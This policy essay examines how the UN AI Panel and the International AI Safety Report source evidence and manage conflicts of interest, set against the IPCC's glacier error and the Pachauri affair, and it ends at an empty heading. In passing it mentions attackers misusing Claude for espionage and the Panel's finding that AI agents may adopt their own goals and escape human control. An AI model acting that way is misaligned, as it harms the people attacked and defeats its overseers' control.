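The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 386 references, none marked with an asterisk. Journal articles, preprints, UN documents and news stories appear in one undivided list. About twenty entries name an AI company as author or publisher, including a blog post by Google's chief executive, several Anthropic web pages, and posts by the Russian companies Sber and Yandex. The list also includes two consultancies, McKinsey and the Russian firm Yakov and Partners. There are fewer than 386 distinct sources because some appear more than once, including an OECD volume on education that has three entries.

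Some of the company sources are unobjectionable. The Panel's members cite the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to show that developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds. A company is the best source for what its own policy says, though not necessarily for whether the policy works. In the next sentence, the members write that nobody outside the companies verifies these thresholds, citing two pages by Anthropic, one of the companies concerned.

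Other entries would have failed a careful check. One is an OpenAI "company communication" about a $110 billion funding round, with no title or link, so a reader cannot retrieve it. Another is Anthropic's account of a cyber-espionage campaign, which the members cite in a passage on how people might misuse openly released models. The incident is good evidence that AI can help attackers, but the attackers used Claude, a closed model that Anthropic could monitor and cut off, so it is weak evidence about open models.

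A week after publication, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made a broader complaint. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the Panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems while basing its claims about capabilities on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". Its examples were benchmark scores and the estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling.

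The Panel strongly criticises developers. Its members write that companies largely design the methods by which others judge their safety, that government experts mostly see the test data companies choose to share, and that assurance therefore depends on "developer goodwill". But they do not explain how they allowed for this in their own use of company evidence.

The complaint is more convincing than its examples. The doubling estimate comes from METR, and the Panel took most of its benchmark scores from Epoch AI, a research group. Neither organisation develops the models being tested. "Developer-adjacent" is a loose term for them, but it has some basis, because OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks in question, and had access to most of its problems. An outside test funded by a company is still better evidence than a company's own test, and an assessment should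 put the two in separate categories.

Tucker and colleagues ask the Panel to publish its method for assessing evidence and the evidence that others submit to it. They also want the Panel's wording to show how well supported each position is. The Panel could do all of this in its first full report without excluding any sources.

### A count of references in the 2026 report

A count of 93 consecutive references in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, numbers 22 to 114, gives some idea of how much an AI assessment relies on unreviewed work. The references come from the background chapter, where Bengio and colleagues explain how developers build general-purpose AI and what it can do.

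For this count, each reference's category depends on the version that the writers cite. A paper on a preprint server counts as a preprint even if a company or institute issued it or a conference later accepted it. Papers in conference proceedings count as peer reviewed, because computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. Company publications include system cards, product pages and corporate surveys.

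| Type of source | References | With an asterisk | Dated 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed articles and conference papers | 24 | 0 | 3 |
| Preprints | 50 | 19 | 23 |
| Company publications | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Reports and web pages from institutes, non-profits and governments | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Books and news articles | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **93** | **29** | **37** |

Peer-reviewed work makes up 26% of the sample and preprints 54%. Journal articles alone, which Bjurström and Polk counted for the IPCC, make up 12% (11 references). That is a third of the share in the IPCC's volume on limiting emissions, the lowest of the three volumes. The comparison is rough because AI researchers value conferences more than climate researchers do, and some of the preprints have since passed peer review.

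The asterisks mark 31% of the references as company work. At least six of the 24 peer-reviewed papers also came wholly or mainly from researchers at Google or OpenAI, including the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. Counting these papers raises the companies' share to about 38%.

Evidence that has not been peer reviewed raises fairly little concern in a background chapter, since much of the chapter describes established techniques. The report's section on cyberattacks is likely to depend more on company threat reports, because companies hold the records of how attackers used their models. A repeat of the count there should separate a company's research from its statements about its own products, since the same asterisk marks both.

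### Choosing what to do with unreviewed evidence

**Excluding evidence that has not been peer reviewed** is the easiest policy to administer, but it would remove 69 of the 93 references in the sample above. It would affect the newest references most, since only three of the 37 dated 2025 had passed peer review. One of those three, a survey of AI agents, is older than its date suggests, having first appeared as a preprint in September 2023.

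METR released its study of task length in March 2025, but NeurIPS, which accepted it, did not meet until December. Assessors who waited for the reviewed version would have gone without the finding for more than eight months. In that time, the length of tasks that leading AI systems could complete would have at least doubled at the pace the study found. Other evidence is never peer reviewed, because companies do not submit system cards or threat reports to journals. An assessment that excluded these documents would describe models that developers had already replaced and contain little about how people misuse current ones.

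Excluding work that has not been peer reviewed does protect an assessment from research that fails under scrutiny, such as the preprint on AI and scientific discovery that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disowned in 2025. But peer review offers only partial protection, and other precautions have fewer drawbacks.

**Labelling** is the easiest of these options to adopt. The International AI Safety Report already labels some sources with an asterisk, and the UN AI Panel could do the same in its next report. The main drawback is that a crude label can mislead. The 2026 report gives the same mark to a general research paper by Google scientists, OpenAI's system card for its own agent, and a McKinsey survey. Readers may discount all three equally, or learn to ignore the mark.

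A better label would show whether a source's authors were assessing their own employer's product, and whether outsiders could inspect the data. Readers could then judge which way the source is likely to be biased. A company has an obvious interest in reporting that its model is safe. It is more believable when it reports that it could not rule out its model helping a novice build a weapon, as several companies did in 2025, although such a warning also advertises how capable the model is. The IPCC's experience suggests that someone other than the report's authors has to check that they use whichever label the body chooses.

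**Archiving** means saving a dated copy of every source that might change. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. It cites a live leaderboard, where new scores appear whenever someone tests a new model, so a reader who follows the link later may find neither figure. Companies also revise system cards and reorganise their websites. Archiving takes a few minutes per source, though a body that wants to publish the copies also needs to take care over copyright. The IPCC's old requirement to send in copies of unpublished material had much the same purpose. An archive can still contain bad sources, so it helps critics find errors but does not prevent them.

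**Tracing a claim to its primary source** would have prevented the glacier error. The AI bodies have reason to do this because they cite each other. The Panel's members write that several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report. That report's references on the subject include a preprint and a news article in *Nature*. The primary sources are announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI engaged three former medallists to mark its answers. The claim is correct, but a reader of the Panel's report cannot tell that the two companies had different kinds of outside confirmation.

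Tracing claims to their sources takes expert time. A writer may need an hour to follow one claim through three documents, and the acknowledgements in the 2026 report name only one person who helped with the quality control and formatting of citations. Software can do some of the searching. Al Khourdajie warned in 2025 that AI tools could misrepresent the sources they cited and could not weigh the quality of a study. The tools have improved since, but a person should still read the passage that supports an important claim. A team short of time could limit full tracing to claims in the summary and any sentence with a number or a date. The glacier sentence was not in the summary, but it would have been traced because it contained a date.

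Assessors also cannot always verify a claim by tracing it to its source, a problem climate scientists rarely face. When a company reports that it has detected a spying campaign, for example, the underlying records are private. An assessor can confirm that the report exists and that others have quoted it accurately, but not that the events happened as described.

**Independent replication** is the only one of these measures that tests whether a finding is true, but it is also by far the most expensive. Outsiders need access to the model, sometimes including its internal workings, and the developer can refuse. They also need money for computing and enough time to finish before the developer withdraws the model. Replication is easiest for openly released models, which anyone with the equipment can test without permission, but these are usually somewhat behind the best models. Threat reports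 cannot be replicated, though victims, governments or other companies may be able to corroborate them.

Neither AI body was set up to run experiments, so its writers would have to look for replications, ask evaluators or government institutes to attempt them, and say which findings have not been replicated. They could reasonably do this for the ten or twenty findings that most affect their conclusions. If a headline claim rests only on a developer's word, they should name the developer and say in the same sentence that nobody else has confirmed the result.

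## Choosing authors and managing conflicts of interest

When a newspaper accused the IPCC's chairman of profiting from climate policy in December 2009, the organisation had no conflict-of-interest policy for judging the accusation. Its authors and leaders did not have to declare private stakes, such as jobs, shareholdings or research grants, that could distort their judgement in their public roles.

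### The allegations against Rajendra Pachauri

Pachauri drew no salary from the IPCC. He earned his living as head of The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI) in New Delhi, and he also advised banks and companies, some of which had money in carbon trading or clean energy. Christopher Booker and Richard North alleged in the *Sunday Telegraph* of 20 December 2009 that these connections had made him a fortune. Pachauri denied it and said his fees went to TERI.

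TERI hired the accountants KPMG to examine Rajendra Pachauri's finances from April 2008 to December 2009. KPMG reported that Deutsche Bank, Toyota and others had paid TERI for his advice, and found no evidence that he had gained personally in a way that created a conflict of interest. In August 2010 the *Sunday Telegraph* withdrew its article about him and apologised, accepting KPMG's finding that he had not made millions of dollars.

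Critics objected that KPMG worked for TERI and relied on records that TERI and Pachauri supplied. A larger gap was that the accountants looked for personal enrichment, although the head of an institute may also want the institute to prosper. In January 2010 newspapers reported that TERI had won grants to study Himalayan glaciers and that it employed Syed Hasnain, the glaciologist whose interview was the original source of the 2035 date. The grants came after the 2007 report, so they cannot explain the error. But critics could suggest that the grants were a motive for Pachauri's scorn towards people who questioned the date. The IPCC had no procedure for deciding whether such a link mattered.

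The InterAcademy Council's committee noted the questions about Pachauri's advisory work but did not investigate them because that was outside its remit. It recommended a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy for everyone responsible for a report, from the chair to the support staff.

### The policy the IPCC adopted

Member governments adopted a policy in May 2011 and agreed the detailed procedures that November. By then the IPCC had already chosen the authors of its fifth assessment, so it had to introduce the rules to people who were at work. The process runs as follows:

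1. Candidates for the Bureau, lead authors, review editors and the professional staff of the working groups fill in a standard form before they take up their roles. They list relevant jobs, consultancies, investments and company research funding, as well as unpaid positions such as a seat on a campaign group's board. Outside reviewers and people who contribute only short passages are exempt.
2. Authors and review editors send their forms to the Bureau of their working group. Candidates for the IPCC's leadership answer to a Conflict of Interest Committee, made up of the organisation's most senior elected officers and legal experts from its two parent UN agencies.
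3. The Bureau or committee decides whether a current interest could significantly impair the person's objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage.
4. A person with a conflict can try to remove it, for instance by selling shares or giving up a post. Anyone who cannot do so is ineligible, though they may ask for a review of the decision.
5. In exceptional cases an author with a unique contribution to make may stay despite a conflict, provided the IPCC can manage it. The IPCC must then publish the conflict and its reasons.
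6. Everyone must report later changes. The forms themselves stay confidential.

The IPCC regards a scientist who holds a strong opinion but gains nothing from it as having a bias rather than a conflict of interest, and it deals with bias by putting people who disagree on the same team. A job in an affected industry does not disqualify anyone either, and employees of ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco have since served as authors or review editors.

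The policy handles poorly the problem of authors assessing their own work. In May 2011, the month the policy was adopted, the IPCC announced a special report on renewable energy with the claim that renewables could meet close to 80% of the world's energy needs by mid-century. The figure came from the most optimistic of four scenarios examined in depth. Greenpeace had helped to produce that scenario, and its employee Sven Teske was the scenario's lead author and a lead author of the IPCC chapter that assessed it. The scenario had passed peer review and Teske was one of many authors, but even some supporters of climate action objected that he was assessing his own work.

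A disclosure form would not have helped much, because everybody could see where Teske worked. IPCC authors regularly assess studies they helped write, which is hard to avoid in a small field. A narrower rule would be more useful, requiring a colleague to draft any passage that judges an author's own study and a review editor to check it.

The other weakness is secrecy. Senior IPCC figures mostly judge their own colleagues' conflicts of interest, and outsiders cannot see how strictly they do it. A journalist today could learn little more about an author's shareholdings than in 2009.

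### Ties and donors at the UN AI Panel

Members of the UN AI Panel must follow more rules than Pachauri did. They must disclose their interests, and they have the legal status of "experts on mission", which the UN gives to outsiders who carry out a task for it. They may not take instructions from a government or any other outside body, or use the position for private gain. They are unpaid, according to a summary of a UN press briefing on Citizen Portal, so most of them depend on another employer.

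Four of the 40 panel members work for large US technology companies, Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* identify them as Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford.

Oweke's count leaves out Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank whose post on AI is listed in the preliminary report's references. Five more members founded or run smaller technology or data businesses, including Román Orús of Multiverse Computing and Awa Bousso Dramé of CoastGIS. At least a quarter of the Panel therefore has, or has had, a commercial role in the field. Some members also have government ties. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Neznamov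 chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

None of this is secret or against the rules. But the biographies are only a few lines long, and they don't show who owns shares in an AI company, who consults for one, or whose laboratory depends on one for grants. Members have to disclose these interests, but the UN does not appear to have published the disclosures or explained who reads them and what happens when someone finds a conflict.

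Governments widely agreed that the Panel needed protection from the big technology companies, according to Oweke, but they left its rules of procedure out of the founding resolution. The Panel's bureau, which consists of the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, has to write these rules, which will apply to its own members. At the IPCC, by contrast, member governments decide the conflict-of-interest policy.

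The September 2026 brief on OpenAI's agents shows why those rules matter. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so a Microsoft employee might have reason to prefer a gentle account of the incident. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, so their employees might have reason to prefer a harsh one. The Panel does not appear to have said whether any of them helped to draft the brief or stepped aside.

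Funding raises similar questions. Before an AI summit in India in February 2026, a reporter asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres how the UN would pay for the Panel within its existing resources. Guterres said he expected to find funding, according to the UN transcript. The preliminary report later listed four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic organisation set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife, Pam.

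Tucker and colleagues, who also criticised the Panel's use of company evidence, note that the Panel has not disclosed the amounts donated, separated money from in-kind support, or set out any conditions the donors attached. The report also contains no declarations of members' interests. They add that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. The IPCC also relies on voluntary contributions, but its budget papers list what each government gives.

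Three of the five reforms they want concern the Panel's methods. Besides being open about its evidence, the Panel would explain how it sets priorities, defines consensus and handles minority views, release records of its deliberations and its responses to expert feedback, and present competing positions where members disagree. The other two reforms concern interests and money:

- Every member should publish a full declaration of interests, and the Panel should disclose the size and terms of its funding. A standing committee should manage conflicts, with rules on when members must step aside and attention to balance in author teams.
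- Donors should pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular output. The UN should also separate the Panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which sits in an office with policy aims of its own.

Tucker and colleagues assign the last two reforms, pooled funding and published declarations of interest, to member states and the UN. That is right for pooled funding, but the Panel can publish declarations on its own. Its bureau can write the rule, and until then members can volunteer the information, as the critics did. Virginia Dignum disclosed that she had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and the critics' editor at Tech Policy Press disclosed that the publication, too, had received money from the Omidyar Network.

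### The *Byline Times* allegations

On 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel released its first thematic brief, the British newspaper *Byline Times* published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses.

For now the acknowledgement rests on the newspaper's account, because the UN does not appear to have published a statement and no other news organisation appears to have confirmed the story. Even if the account is accurate, the admission would be limited, since the UN requires members to disclose their interests because it expects some of them to have conflicts. Acknowledging a conflict would not mean that it had altered the Panel's conclusions, and no inquiry has found that it did.

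Regardless of what *Byline Times* established, some links between the Panel's leaders and investors in AI are on the public record. Yoshua Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025 to develop safer forms of AI. Its early backers included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy; and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt took part. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit. The Omidyar Network invested in Maria Ressa's news site, Rappler, in 2015 and donated its stake to the site's managers in 2018.

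An investor in Anthropic gains if the company prospers, but Tallinn and Open Philanthropy have also spent heavily on research and campaigning about the dangers of advanced AI. It is hard to say whether they would want a reassuring report or an alarming one, and there is no evidence that they asked for either. Ressa's link concerns a stake that the donor gave up eight years before the Panel first met.

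Bengio's position at LawZero deserves more attention than who funds the organisation, because it resembles Pachauri's position at TERI. Each man led an international assessment while running an institute that raises money for work on the same subject. In September the Panel concluded that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, which is also much of the reason LawZero exists. Many researchers with no connection to LawZero agree with the conclusion, and Bengio argued for it before he founded the organisation, so the overlap does not prove impropriety. But an IPCC chair now has to declare professional interests of this kind.

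Little seems to have changed in response. After the article appeared, the menu on the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* still listed members, publications and a timeline, but not declarations of interest. The longer this continues, the more the Panel leaves it to journalists to list its members' ties, as the IPCC did in 2009, and even ordinary connections then reach readers as if they had been hidden.

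### The writers of the International AI Safety Report

No newspaper appears to have investigated the International AI Safety Report in the same way. AI companies review its drafts but do not write it, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Its writers come from universities, policy institutes such as RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, and organisations that measure or test AI systems, including Epoch AI and Apollo Research.

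Evaluators like these know the evidence on advanced models better than almost anyone outside the companies, but they have interests of their own. Apollo Research depends on developers for access to the unreleased models it tests, and it has worked for several of the companies the report covers. Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark with funding from OpenAI. Such organisations may hesitate to offend developers, and they may also gain if governments conclude that AI needs much more testing. Some donors to policy institutes have strong views about AI risk or own shares in AI companies.

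The report lists its writers' affiliations but does not appear to include statements of their funding, consultancies or investments. Readers can see that a writer works for an evaluator but not who pays the evaluator. The report also has Teske's problem, since it draws on measurements by its writers' own employers. With a team of about 30, the editors could easily solve both problems by adding a page of declarations and assigning any passage that judges an employer's work to someone who doesn't work there. The page should also include Bengio's role at LawZero, since he has final responsibility for the text.

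### How other bodies disclose interests

Other scientific bodies have had to decide how much the public should see, and they have reached quite different answers.

| Body | What the public can see | Who judges conflicts | People employed by affected companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Every expert's declaration, in a searchable database | The agency, under fixed rules | Cannot sit on committees, but may answer questions |
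| World Health Organization (WHO) | Experts' names and biographies before a meeting; relevant interests in the report | WHO officials, case by case | Normally excluded from advisory groups |
| IPCC | Only the conflicts it accepts as exceptions | Working-group Bureaus and a central committee | Eligible |
| EU AI Act scientific panel | Every expert's declaration | The European Commission's AI Office | Excluded if the company provides AI |
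| UN AI Panel | Short biographies | Not published | Eligible |
| International AI Safety Report | Writers' affiliations | Not published | Review drafts but do not write |

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, has the strictest system. It limits what experts may do based on the kind of interest they declare, how recent it is, and their role. A committee's chair faces tighter limits than an ordinary member. Officials can apply these rules consistently and outsiders can check the result, but the agency needs staff to process thousands of forms. The agency decides whether companies may sell particular products, so a biased expert could be worth a lot of money to one of them.

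WHO, like the IPCC, learned the value of disclosure in 2010. That June the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that experts who helped write WHO's guidance on pandemic flu had also done paid work for makers of flu drugs, and that WHO had not published those interests. WHO was also withholding the names of the members of the committee that advised it during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, to protect them from pressure. An independent review later found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but criticised its lack of transparency. As with Pachauri, the experts' critics had months to suggest serious wrongdoing before anyone published the facts.

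The closest model for AI is the scientific panel that advises the EU on enforcing its AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), panel members must have no conflicts of interest with AI providers, and each makes a public declaration. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is legally required to manage and prevent conflicts. The panel can warn the office that a model poses an EU-wide risk, which may lead to an evaluation of the model and extra obligations for its developer. An expert on the EU panel can therefore cost a company money more directly than a member of the UN AI Panel can.

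Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN AI Panel adopt the European Medicines Agency's level of disclosure. They are right about published declarations of interest, and the EU AI Act panel shows that AI experts will accept them. The agency's full set of restrictions would be excessive for a 40-member body that cannot approve or ban anything.

People may be more candid on confidential forms, and climate scientists know how readily opponents use personal details against them. Members from countries where public life is dangerous have stronger reasons for caution. The Panel can meet most of these concerns by publishing the organisation, the type of interest and a broad band for its value, while leaving out home addresses, exact sums and relatives' names.

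### When the best-informed people have a stake

A strict conflict-of-interest policy can also exclude the people an assessment most needs. The 2007 Asia chapter had no glaciologist among its lead authors. A glaciologist would probably have struck out the 2035 date at first reading, and no conflict-of-interest rule would have supplied that expertise.

Much of the expertise on AI is inside the companies that build it. Their engineers know how the latest models behave before release and which safety tests are easy to pass. Many academics depend on the same companies for research money, computing power or access to models. Oweke notes that industry funds so much AI research that the field leans towards commercial applications and neglects effects on society.

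The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, dated January 2026, rejects rigid standards for the organisation's own study panels, on the grounds that a conflict in one situation may be acceptable "and even desirable" in another. The organisation's predecessor, the InterAcademy Council, had called for a rigorous policy at the IPCC. Under the IAP policy, the academies that nominate candidates work through a checklist of four questions, which they do not have to return, and candidates sign a statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts. This is flexible, but it relies on nominators who want their own candidates to succeed, and it would leave little on file to defend an appointment if a newspaper challenged it.

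The case for appointing company employees is also weaker than it first appears. Their contracts usually forbid them to share what they know about unreleased models or internal incidents, so a panel that appoints them takes on the conflict of interest without gaining much of that knowledge. The European Commission excluded anyone with a conflict involving an AI provider and still found 60 experts for the AI Act panel, at least 80% of them from Europe. A worldwide search that drew more than 2,600 applications could surely have filled 40 places on similar terms. Those terms would have excluded some good candidates, including researchers from poorer countries, where a foreign company may run one of the few well-equipped laboratories. Tadesse, for example, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

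An assessment can use the knowledge of experts who have conflicts of interest without letting them decide its conclusions. The European Medicines Agency invites such experts to act as witnesses. They give information and answer the committee's questions, then leave before it deliberates. Both AI bodies could question company staff in the same way and publish a note of what the staff said.

Recusal, in which a member steps aside from a particular discussion, works well for interests that affect only part of a report. A co-founder of a company that makes AI for farming can skip the passage on agriculture and work on everything else. Recusal works less well for employees of the leading AI developers, because nearly every chapter affects their employer's interests. They should at least recuse themselves from passages about their own company, its direct rivals or the laws that would bind it, and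 the published report should record these recusals.

Balanced author teams help address bias, which recusal and declarations of interest do not. Tucker and colleagues observed in July that the Panel's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of its best-known members, whose integrity they did not doubt. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson asked in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) why the Panel had chosen an incident with AI agents for its first brief. They argued that the Panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a fault in the models and had given too little weight to making companies legally liable.

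Their reading is open to dispute, since the Panel also faulted basic cybersecurity and discussed liability in the brief. But most of the Panel's members are computer scientists, and none of the 40 biographies mentions expertise in corporate liability. A liability lawyer in the drafting group would have forced the members to debate the point before publication. The Panel can consult outside experts, so it could have brought one in without changing its membership.

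Balancing the views on an author team also has limits. It works best for choosing topics and interpreting mixed evidence. Averaging the estimates of five company employees and five industry critics will not show correctly how often a safeguard fails, and members who see themselves as representing a side may bargain over the wording.

Assessment bodies should publish their members' declarations of interests before deciding who should step aside or whether a team is balanced, because both decisions depend on knowing those interests. A member of the UN AI Panel could probably complete a declaration in an afternoon, covering employers, shareholdings, paid advice, research funding and board seats over the past three or four years. The Panel has until its first full annual report in May 2027 to collect and publish all 40 declarations.

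## Reviewing drafts and giving review editors authority

Reviewers questioned the passage on Himalayan glaciers several months before the IPCC published it, and one pointed out that it contradicted itself. The authors noted that they had failed to clarify the point, but left the passage unchanged. Two review editors, whose job was to check that authors dealt properly with comments, approved the chapter.

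### What reviewers said about the glaciers

Six experts read the glacier section in the first full draft of the Asia chapter, and none criticised it, according to *Climate change assessments*, the InterAcademy Council's 2010 report on the IPCC. Reviewers had until 21 July 2006 to comment on the second draft, and experts made twelve comments on the same section. The IPCC's *Government and Expert Review of Second Order Draft* (2006) records the comments and replies. The table gives the main expert comments, along with two from governments.

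| Reviewer | Comment | Authors' reply | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben-Gurion University | "100,000? You just said it will disappear." | "Missed to clarify this one" | Contradiction remains |
| David Saltz | Delete a sentence about "catastrophic" rates of decay | Edited | Sentence gone |
| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Large glaciers in the Karakoram seem to be growing; names four papers | Could not get the papers; will consider them later | Claim unchanged |
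| Poh Poh Wong, National University of Singapore | Give retreat rates from elsewhere, to show that Himalayan glaciers are shrinking faster | Section revised | Claim remains, without the comparison |
| Clair Hanson, IPCC support staff | Only one reference in the whole section | References added | Cites WWF for the 2035 claim |
| Government of Japan | What level of confidence does the claim have? | Revised and edited | "Likely" added to the sentence on area |
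| Government of India, on the draft summary | A "very drastic conclusion"; cite a source or delete it | Text cut and reworded | Claim absent from the summary |

Saltz, an ecologist, did not need to know about ice to see the contradiction. He also asked what "its" meant in "its total area". The authors answered "Glaciers" and kept the pronoun. His question came close to the source of the error, because the two areas in that sentence almost certainly described glaciers worldwide, not Himalayan glaciers.

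The InterAcademy Council's committee counted Fowler's comment as the other one about the false claim, but she had attached it to a later line, which blamed the glaciers' retreat mainly on global warming. Her sources would still have helped, because one of them reported that glaciers in the central Karakoram had expanded in the late 1990s while mountain glaciers elsewhere declined. The authors' excuse was also weak, since one of the papers had appeared in *Nature* and another was already in the draft's reference list, with its first author's name misspelt.

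The draft that the IPCC sent to reviewers gave no source for the 2035 sentence, and Hanson asked for references. The authors later cited the WWF report, apparently to meet complaints like hers, so review made the passage look more careful and better sourced without making it more accurate. They added the citation after the last round of expert review, and no outside expert had a chance to check it.

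The Hindu, reporting on the committee's findings, noted that neither of the two comments on the claim came from India's government or an Indian expert. India did object to the draft summary, and that objection succeeded. Nobody seems to have asked whether a statement too drastic for the summary should stay in the chapter.

Another warning never reached the log. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist who was a lead author on another part of the 2007 assessment, said in January 2010 that he had alerted colleagues to the error in late 2006. *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of the IPCC, quotes a press article in which Kaser said he had written to Murari Lal, one of the Asia chapter's leading authors, and Lal said he had never received the letter. An assessment body can avoid this kind of dispute by having late warnings sent to a single address,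 where staff log each one.

Reviewers did miss one error in the section. A table in the draft gave the Pindari glacier's retreat between 1845 and 1966 as 2,840 metres, and the average as 135.2 metres a year. The correct average is about 23.5 metres a year. None of the twelve comments mentioned the error, and the wrong figure appeared in the published report. Reviewers notice odd sentences more readily than they redo calculations, so somebody has to check the arithmetic separately.

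### How the review editors approved the chapter

Review editors completed a form for each chapter, confirming that the review had followed the IPCC's rules, that the final draft reflected this, and that the text properly reflected scientific controversies. The forms for the impacts volume are in the IPCC's *Sign-off letters from Review Editors* (2008). Shuzo Nishioka answered yes to all three statements for the Asia chapter on 23 January 2007, but noted that the authors had run short of time and missed some "trivial editorial points", which he did not specify. Daniel Murdiyarso also answered yes to all three two days later and added no comment.

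The working group's leaders already had reason to worry about this chapter. In August 2006, its co-chairs and their staff told the authors that they had not paid proper attention to earlier review comments, that several sections had few or no references, and that the chapter was about 25% too long. The authors replied, "Hopefully addressed this time". The leaders do not appear to have arranged any extra checking.

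The Asia chapter received 1,553 comments over two drafts, fewer than most chapters in the volume, so an unusual number of comments cannot explain the failure. The opening chapter, on changes already observed, received the most, 2,767, and one of its review editors still checked the authors' replies very carefully.

That editor, Andrew Watkinson, sent the authors a dozen queries. In several replies in the log, the authors had promised to do something, and he asked whether they had done it. Elsewhere they had written "NA", meaning "not applicable", and he asked whether it meant "not accepted" and, if so, why. He also found Lake Baikal, which is in Asia, listed under Europe. The authors answered him point by point within about a week.

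Ivan Nijs did similar work on the Europe chapter. He compared the replies with the new draft and found, for example, a table that the authors had only partly changed as promised. If Murdiyarso or Nishioka had made the same comparison, "Missed to clarify this one" would have been hard to overlook.

All of these editors worked under the same rules. The log's instructions required authors to complete it to the review editors' satisfaction, so Murdiyarso and Nishioka could have sent it back. But the form let an editor approve a chapter by answering yes three times, and did not require a list of unresolved comments. Not responding could also count as approval. Wolfgang Cramer missed the deadline for the volume's technical summary because he was overwhelmed by the number of comments. He wrote that he understood the IPCC's staff had already counted him as having signed off, then checked enough to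 confirm his approval late.

### What the InterAcademy Council recommended

The InterAcademy Council's committee blamed the authors for not considering thoughtful comments carefully, and the review editors for not making them do so. Nearly everyone it consulted wanted review editors to have more authority. The committee recommended that the IPCC encourage the editors to use the authority they already had, with better guidance and perhaps staff support. It asked them to pay special attention to comments that pointed out contradictions, possible errors or literature the authors had overlooked.

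The committee also wanted authors to spend more of their time on the comments that mattered most. Soon after a round of review closed, the review editors would summarize the most significant issues. Authors would give a detailed written answer to each, a short answer to other substantive comments, and none to corrections of grammar or style. The Asia authors had answered dozens of minor comments with "Appropriate editing made", and their reply to Saltz's objection was about as short.

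Even the IPCC's long review process did not produce critical comments on every subject, so the committee also suggested looking for qualified reviewers to fill the gaps, including authors from other chapters. Kaser was an obvious candidate for the glacier section.

The committee conceded that these reforms would not make review independent. The co-chairs who ran each volume also chose its review editors. The rules at the time, quoted in Climate Audit's *IPCC Review Editors Comments Online*, allowed members of the working group's Bureau to serve as review editors.

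The InterAcademy Council's committee pointed to the US National Research Council (NRC) as an alternative. About 30 members of the American national academies sit on the NRC's Report Review Committee, which has its own staff and answers to the NRC's governing board. The NRC does not release a report until the Report Review Committee is satisfied with the authors' response to review. The IPCC could have set up something similar or asked an international scientific body to do the work, although the InterAcademy Council's committee was unsure which body had the standing and capacity.

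### The IPCC's current rules

Member governments adopted guidance for review editors in 2011 and revised the IPCC's procedures. Each chapter now has two to four review editors. They help find reviewers, attend the meetings where authors discuss comments, and advise on controversial points. They must ensure that authors properly consider all substantive comments, and they submit a written report at the end. If experts still differ significantly over the science, the review editors must ensure that an annex to the IPCC report describes the disagreement.

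Much of this was already in the rules before 2010. The lead authors are still responsible for the final text, and the working group's Bureau still chooses the review editors. So the IPCC clarified the review editors' role but did not adopt the independent selection that its reviewers had described.

The IPCC went further on openness, and now has to publish the drafts it sent for review, the comments and the authors' responses once a report is final. The old rules required an archive but not online publication. The IPCC had nevertheless put the comments on the 2007 impacts volume online, and the InterAcademy Council's committee said that this record had made its analysis of the glacier error possible.

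The published logs are long and fairly easy to use. The IPCC's *SROCC First Order Draft Expert Review Comments* (2019) contains 140 pages of comments on the mountain chapter of a special report on oceans and ice. Each entry gives the reviewer's name and country, and the chapter's authors usually reply with a standard phrase such as "Accepted" or "Taken into account" and then an explanation.

The IPCC also publishes comments from its opponents. Its *First Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* for the sea-level chapter of its latest assessment includes a submission from Nils-Axel Mörner, a Swedish critic of mainstream sea-level research. He wrote that he had withdrawn from an earlier review because he thought the chapter was so poor. Anyone who suspects that the IPCC ignored him can read his comments and the authors' replies.

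### Review of the International AI Safety Report

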